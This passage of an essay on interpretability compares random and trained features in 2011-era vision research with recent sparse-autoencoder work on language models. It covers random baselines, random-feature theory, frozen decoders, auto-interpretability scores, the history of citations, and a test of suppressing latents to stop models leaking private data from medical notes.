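The same experiments show that a latent's label can be misleading. One latent was active when the model said that it was an AI without feelings. As this latent was amplified more strongly, the rate of such disclaimers fell from 87.5 percent to 34.4 percent and then to zero, although the label suggested that it would rise. At the middle strength, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation, often repetitively.

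In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the harshest of these tests. They trained three language models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on artificial medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then tried to stop the models from revealing these details. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text. By that measure, which earlier work had used to judge success, 17 of the 36 interventions worked.

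Only one passed when Lee and colleagues also required the private tokens to fall in the model's ranking and both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction of equal size. When they lowered the requirement to twice the random effect, only three passed. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, random directions reduced the probability of private text more than the chosen latent did for all four types of information. For names, each of 20 randomly chosen latents also reduced it more. In layer 8 of the Llama model, the latent chosen for names reduced the probability more than the random directions did, but less than 14 of 20 random latents.

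The only successful intervention was suppressing a latent for names in layer 16 of the Llama model. None of 20 random latents had a comparable effect, and suppressing the name latent changed the model's accuracy on three tests of medical and general knowledge by at most one point. Two of the failed interventions lowered their models' accuracy by 12 to 34 points.

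## What the cases share, and why the baselines had to be run again

The table lists the main comparisons between learned features and random or simple ones. The last column shows what learning still added, on the same test or a related one.

| Case | Baseline | Score | Baseline result | Learned result | What learning still added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues | Two stages of random filters | Accuracy, Caltech-101 | 62.9 | 65.5 | Much lower error on NORB with many labels |
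| Saxe and colleagues | Random filters | Accuracy, NORB | 95.2 | 96.1 | 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Coates and colleagues | K-means | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 77.9 | 73.4 | Nothing; the autoencoder lost |
| Coates and Ng | Dictionary of random patches | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 79.4 | Probably more with small dictionaries |
| Coates and Ng | Dictionary of random weights | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 79.4 | The 6.2 points |
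| Yosinski and colleagues | Three random layers | Accuracy, ImageNet | Near chance | 57.5 | Almost everything |
| Wieting and Kiela | Random sentence encoder | Average of ten tasks | 82.7 | 84.5 | Word order, in a second trained encoder |
| Hewitt and Liang | Untrained recurrent network | Tagging accuracy | 96.3 | 97.2 | 9.8 points on grammatical dependencies |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Random transformer | Chess board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | Almost everything |
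| Heap and colleagues | Random transformers | AUROC of descriptions | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.85 | Describable latents that cover many tokens |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Frozen decoder | Probing with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.28 in explained variance |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Soft-frozen decoder | Editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.13 in probing with five latents |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probes on raw activations | AUROC, 113 tasks | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Readable latents that exposed faults in datasets |
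| Wu and colleagues | Difference in means | Steering, 0 to 2 | 0.239 | 0.165 | Steering without labeled examples |

The gaps are widest where the answer depends on combining many parts of the input, as with a chess position or an image that could show any of 1,000 kinds of object. They are narrow where a local pattern or a single word is mostly enough. No single explanation covers every row. A linear probe does well because it has labels and the whole activation vector, while a random transformer scores well because its latents respond to single tokens. But several rows share a basic design, a trained linear classifier applied to untrained features, and there is a theory of why that works.

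### Random projections with a trained readout

In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht were looking for a cheap substitute for kernel machines. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, so with $N$ examples it needs a table of $N$ by $N$ similarities. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$. Rahimi and Recht replaced the table with $K$ random features,

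$$z_j(x) = \sqrt2\,\cos(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where the entries of $w_j$ come from a standard normal distribution and $b_j$ is a random phase between 0 and 2π. Training changes neither. The product of one feature's values for two inputs is

$$z_j(x)\,z_j(y) = \cos\big(w_j^\top (x-y)\big) + \cos\big(w_j^\top (x+y) + 2b_j\big).$$

The second term averages to zero over all phases, and the first averages to exactly $k(x, y)$ over all $w_j$. The mean of the products over $K$ features therefore estimates the similarity, with a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt K$. Two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and 1,600 random features estimate it with a typical error of about 0.02. A linear classifier trained on these features behaves almost like the kernel machine, which is a strong nonlinear classifier, even though none of the projections are learned.

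In 2008, they extended the argument to other kinds of features. Let $\phi(x; w)$ be any feature with values between −1 and 1, and let $p(w)$ be the distribution from which its weights are drawn. Suppose the function to be learned has the form

$$f(x) = \int \alpha(w)\,\phi(x; w)\,dw, \qquad |\alpha(w)| \le C\,p(w).$$

This function may use every possible feature, each with its own coefficient $\alpha(w)$. The constant $C$ is large if it relies heavily on features that $p$ seldom produces. Now draw $K$ features at random and combine them as

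$$\hat f(x) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha(w_k)}{p(w_k)}\,\phi(x; w_k).$$

The expected value of $\hat f(x)$ is $f(x)$. Each term in the average lies between $-C$ and $C$, so the standard deviation of the average is at most $C/\sqrt K$. Nobody has to know the coefficients, because training the readout searches over all coefficients up to a certain size, including these. For a readout trained on $N$ examples, Rahimi and Recht showed that the extra error compared with the best such $f$ is at most of the order of

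$$C\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big).$$

This is an upper limit, so it can't predict the size of any particular gap. None of the experiments in the table tested it, but it fits many of their results. More random features help, which may be why the 48 random maps of Saxe and colleagues did so well on NORB when Kavukcuoglu's networks, with 8 and 24, did not. The distribution of the features also matters, and image patches are a better distribution for photographs than Gaussian noise. The $1/\sqrt N$ term may explain why random filters came so close on Caltech-101. With 30 labeled images per category, the shortage of labels causes much of the error whatever the features are. That error shrinks with thousands of labeled images per category, and the limits of the random features then account for more of what remains.

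The theory covers only one layer of random features, not a stack of them. On ImageNet, even several trained layers on top could not make up for three random ones below. The theory's guarantee is also weak when the target depends on a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, because hardly any random draws fall near that direction and $C$ becomes enormous.

Among the autoencoder baselines, the frozen encoder has this design. Its latents are fixed nonlinear projections apart from their thresholds, the decoder is the linear readout, and the target is the activation vector itself. Each token therefore supplies a training example without labeling, and with 500 million of them the $1/\sqrt N$ term should hardly matter. The explained variance was still only 0.48. Sparsity is a likely reason, since Rahimi and Recht's readout uses all its features on every input, while the frozen encoder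 has only 160 of its 73,728 latents active.

### Untrained dictionaries and frozen decoders

The frozen decoder corresponds to the random weights that Coates and Ng used as a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained with a frozen decoder mainly learns which vectors to select from an expressive random dictionary, but they say they have not confirmed this.

One can estimate how much variance a random dictionary explains without looking at any data. Take a centered activation vector $x$ of length one in $n$ dimensions and $m$ uniformly random directions $d_j$. The cosines $a_j$ between them and $x$ are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose the encoder just computes these cosines and keeps the $k$ largest, so that the reconstruction is $s\sum a_j d_j$ for some scale $s$. Let $A$ be the sum of the selected $a_j^2$. All the selected vectors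 lean toward $x$, so they also lean toward each other, and the squared length of the reconstruction comes to about $s^2(A + A^2)$. The error is then

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 \approx 1 - 2sA + s^2(A + A^2),$$

which is lowest at $s = 1/(1+A)$, where the explained variance is $A/(1+A)$.

For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 random directions and 160 active, $A$ is about 0.69 and the estimated explained variance is about 0.41. The frozen BatchTopK decoder with uniformly random vectors reached 0.43. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 directions, the same calculation gives 0.30, and the measured value was 0.27. The calculation doesn't depend on what the activations contain. These frozen decoders therefore seem to get nearly all their explained variance from the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents, and about 0.4 is probably the null value for an autoencoder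 of this size on Gemma.

Small amounts of training then make a large difference. Besides the soft-frozen decoder whose vectors can each turn by up to 37 degrees, Korznikov and colleagues tested two decoders with tighter limits. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, all from uniformly random starting vectors. The second column gives the highest cosine a vector can reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

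| Decoder | Highest cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| May turn 18 degrees | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| May turn 26 degrees | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| May turn 37 degrees | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A turn of 18 degrees closes about three-fifths of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder. Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores hardly change between 18 and 37 degrees, and conclude that these scores cannot show that features are meaningful. But in the first row, which they report separately, the vectors can't turn at all and the editing score is 0.12 lower, so editing does require a little learning in the dictionary. The probing score doesn't drop, as expected, because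 it doesn't use the decoder.

Significance tests comparing the trained and frozen autoencoders also show that training usually helps. Across the layers and designs tested, with three random seeds each, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the frozen version in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds give a test little power, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. In Coates and Ng's results, the best trained dictionary likewise beat the untrained ones with every encoder, often by a small margin.

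How much training the dictionary helped depended on the encoder. With the soft threshold, random patches were 1.3 points behind the best trained dictionary on CIFAR-10. With an encoder that allows only ten active vectors per patch, they were 4.5 points behind, and random weights were 7.5 points behind. Sparse autoencoders also have to work with few active latents, so the near-tie with the soft threshold may make untrained dictionaries look more competitive than they would be in a sparse autoencoder.

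The equivalent of random image patches would be a dictionary of activation vectors copied from the data, and none of the three frozen baselines uses one. Korznikov and colleagues matched the covariance of some of their random vectors to that of real activations, but this does not replace copying activations, because the advantage of image patches over random weights came from structure beyond pairwise correlations.

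Bricken and colleagues used a method similar to this baseline for a different purpose, to reset latents that had stopped responding to any input during training. At four points in the run, they gave each dead latent a new dictionary vector copied from an activation vector, favoring activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Here too, copied data was a better starting point than random weights, but they did not test a dictionary made only of such copies.

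### Accuracy and description

The vision researchers of 2011 wanted features that would help them classify images accurately. If random patches worked as well as a trained dictionary, they could skip the training without losing accuracy. Bricken and colleagues instead want researchers to be able to interpret when each latent is active and how it affects later computation, and they want the latents together to account for much of what the layer does. Researchers could use such a dictionary to show that a network has learned some property of its data, or that it uses this property to produce a particular output.

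For example, the activation (3, 4) is 5 times the dictionary vector (0.6, 0.8), and it is also 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). A linear classifier can work with either code, but the first describes the activation as one feature and the second as two. If the later layers of the network respond only to the direction (0.6, 0.8), the second description is wrong about the network, even though it reconstructs the activation exactly.

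For the vision networks, a tie in accuracy meant that the method needing less computation was good enough. When a trained and a partly random autoencoder tie, they still describe the network differently, so a researcher who wants to understand it can't simply choose the one that needs less computation. The tie is evidence that the score doesn't show which description is better, but it doesn't settle whether the trained autoencoder's description is right.

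The classifiers of 2011 also used thousands of features at once, so no single feature had to mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues consider a similar defense of sparse autoencoders, that groups of latents represent concepts even if single latents do not. They reply that researchers label, steer and edit single latents, so accepting this defense would mean giving up the method's main uses.

The goal from the start was to recover the true features. In December 2022, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested the method on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, where some features were more frequent than others and some tended to occur together. With a suitable L1 penalty, the dictionary vectors came close to the true features, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. The researchers had half expected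 the autoencoder to find directions that reconstructed the data well but didn't match the true features.

The report also warned that reconstruction error can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because with too small a penalty the error was low but the recovery was poor. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues also found low error with poor recovery, using newer designs and a larger dictionary. After its tests on artificial data, Conjecture tried the method on a small language model. The results looked different enough that the team planned more experiments before deciding whether the features were real.

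### Where the vision baselines went

By 2011, researchers knew that a good encoder and a trained classifier can score highly with an untrained dictionary. In 2025 and 2026, researchers treated similar findings about sparse autoencoders as new. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues discuss the vision experiments, so the reasons for the omission have to be inferred from dates, citations and the papers' results.

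The baselines may have fallen out of use along with the methods they tested. In 2011, single-layer features were still competitive. Coates and Ng's best system scored a point higher on CIFAR-10 than the deep supervised network they list for comparison. Once deep supervised networks took over after 2012, new researchers had little practical reason to know how well random patches work as a dictionary.

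The timing fits, but researchers kept using random controls in general, including for saliency maps in 2018 and for sentence encoders and probes in 2019. Heap and colleagues cite the saliency tests of Adebayo and colleagues as their model for a comparison with a random network, so the practice of randomizing the network reached sparse autoencoders through research on explanations. There is no similar link for the practice of randomizing the feature learner.

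### The result in the 2023 appendix

Another possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues had already run the random control in 2023, and the trained model had passed when judged by inspection. An appendix to their paper also reports scores for the shuffled transformer, with mixed results.

Human raters preferred the trained model's latents. These latents also scored higher when Claude had to pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely, with a median of 0.74 compared with 0.5, the chance level, for the shuffled model. But the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score when Claude had to predict from a description how active a latent would be.

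Bricken and colleagues explained this by noting that the shuffled model's latents formed two groups. Latents in one group each responded to a single token, even when only weakly active, which made them trivial to predict. The rest scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. The trained model had fewer single-token latents, and its other latents scored higher than the shuffled model's other latents.

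The test may also have been harder for the trained model. A third of the test examples showed the tokens that most activate a latent, but in other contexts. A latent that depends on context may not activate there, so a description that names only the token will fail. The same description is always correct for a latent that activates on a single token regardless of context. The human ratings, however, were biased toward the trained model, because 3 of the 14 points were for sensible effects on the output, which a model with shuffled weights cannot have.

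This appendix contains much of what Heap and colleagues reported in 2025, including the high automated scores, the single-token latents behind them and the suspicion that the autoencoder was describing the text. Yet they cite the 2023 paper as finding that auto-interpretability scores effectively separated random from trained one-layer transformers, and they connect this with their own finding that the gap is wider for small models. On the automated activation score, the appendix shows the opposite for a model smaller than any of theirs.

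The control passed on inspection but failed on the automated score. It probably reassured readers anyway, because the main text reports only the favorable result. Even Heap and colleagues, who specialize in this question, summarized the result as a pass.

### Scores that spread without their null values

Automated scores spread quickly. The first auto-interpretability method appeared in May 2023, and Heap and colleagues list five papers on sparse autoencoders from 2023 and 2024 that adopted it or something similar. Within five months of the first method, Bricken and colleagues had measured what a random model would get, but researchers seem not to have made a habit of reporting this null value next to the score. Heap and colleagues were still arguing for routine random baselines in 2025.

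The score that compares reconstructions with zeroed activations has a similar history. Bricken and colleagues report 79 percent for the autoencoder they studied most closely and 94.5 percent for their largest, but they already warn in their appendix that zeroing may be an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments whose data they did not publish, a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller layer reached similarly high percentages.

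The same paper says that the team spent a long time looking for a single reliable measure of success and found none. Without one, a score that could rate thousands of latents with little effort was very attractive. This may explain why the scores spread faster than the warnings about them, although none of the papers says so.

### What the papers cite

The vision papers built on each other. Coates and Ng cite Jarrett et al. and Saxe et al. for the surprising success of random weights, and present their own results as extending that work. The later papers do not build on this vision work.

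Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper is also a chapter of Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). The thesis has one reference list for all its chapters, which omits the three vision groups (Jarrett, Saxe and Coates) and Adebayo, though the thesis does not reprint the 2023 paper's appendices. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo but none of the vision groups. Korznikov and colleagues cite none of the four, even though their title, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, closely resembles that of Adebayo and colleagues' paper.

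The citations in the sparse autoencoder papers suggest where their ideas came from. Conjecture's report cites Olshausen and Field, later work on sparse recovery, and a textbook proof that minimizing the L1 norm can recover true features. Bricken and colleagues describe the task as a compressed sensing problem, in which a sparse signal is recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. Korznikov and colleagues cite proofs that dictionary learning is computationally hard. In this tradition, success means finding the true dictionary and does not depend on classification accuracy, so a benchmark like CIFAR-10 would not be an obvious place to look for warnings.

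Bricken also had personal connections to neuroscience. Bricken wrote the thesis in a department of systems biology and based one chapter on a paper written with Bruno Olshausen, who also commented on the 2023 paper before publication. The autoencoders in that chapter have a single hidden layer and are trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. Their units develop edge-like filters, which the thesis presents as resembling receptive fields in the brain. Coates and colleagues had obtained similar filters from the same photographs with k-means.

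The fields were far from completely separate. The thesis cites work on unsupervised feature learning by Yann LeCun's group, to which Jarrett also belonged. Heap and colleagues cite Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes on sparse autoencoders, but not the two comparisons that Ng published with Coates that year. Later work adopted the method mostly without its baselines. The missing citations don't prove that researchers were unaware of the vision results, since some may have known them and considered them irrelevant.

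### A new question, in part

Perhaps the question was new and nobody had forgotten anything. This view is persuasive for random transformers. The early vision systems learned features from pixels, so they had no underlying trained network to randomize. No experiment of that period could have shown whether an autoencoder's latents describe a network or only the text that passes through it. The auto-interpretability score was also new, so someone had to find out what a random network would score. The closest precedent was the work on saliency maps, which Heap and colleagues knew and used.

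The argument is weaker for frozen autoencoders. Coates and Ng separated the dictionary from the encoder, which would have suggested early on that sparse probing tests only the encoder, as Chanin confirmed in 2026. Sparse probing is also a form of classification accuracy, the measure used in 2011, so anyone who offered sparse probing as evidence for a learned dictionary already had a suitable control available.

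Korznikov and colleagues returned to photographs in an appendix. They took existing sparse autoencoders for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and built random ones with the same architecture. They then looked at the ImageNet photographs that activated the rarely active latents. In two of the four layers, some trained latents were clearly more coherent than random ones, but in the other two, many trained latents were hard to interpret. They did not report classification accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with the experiments of 2011.
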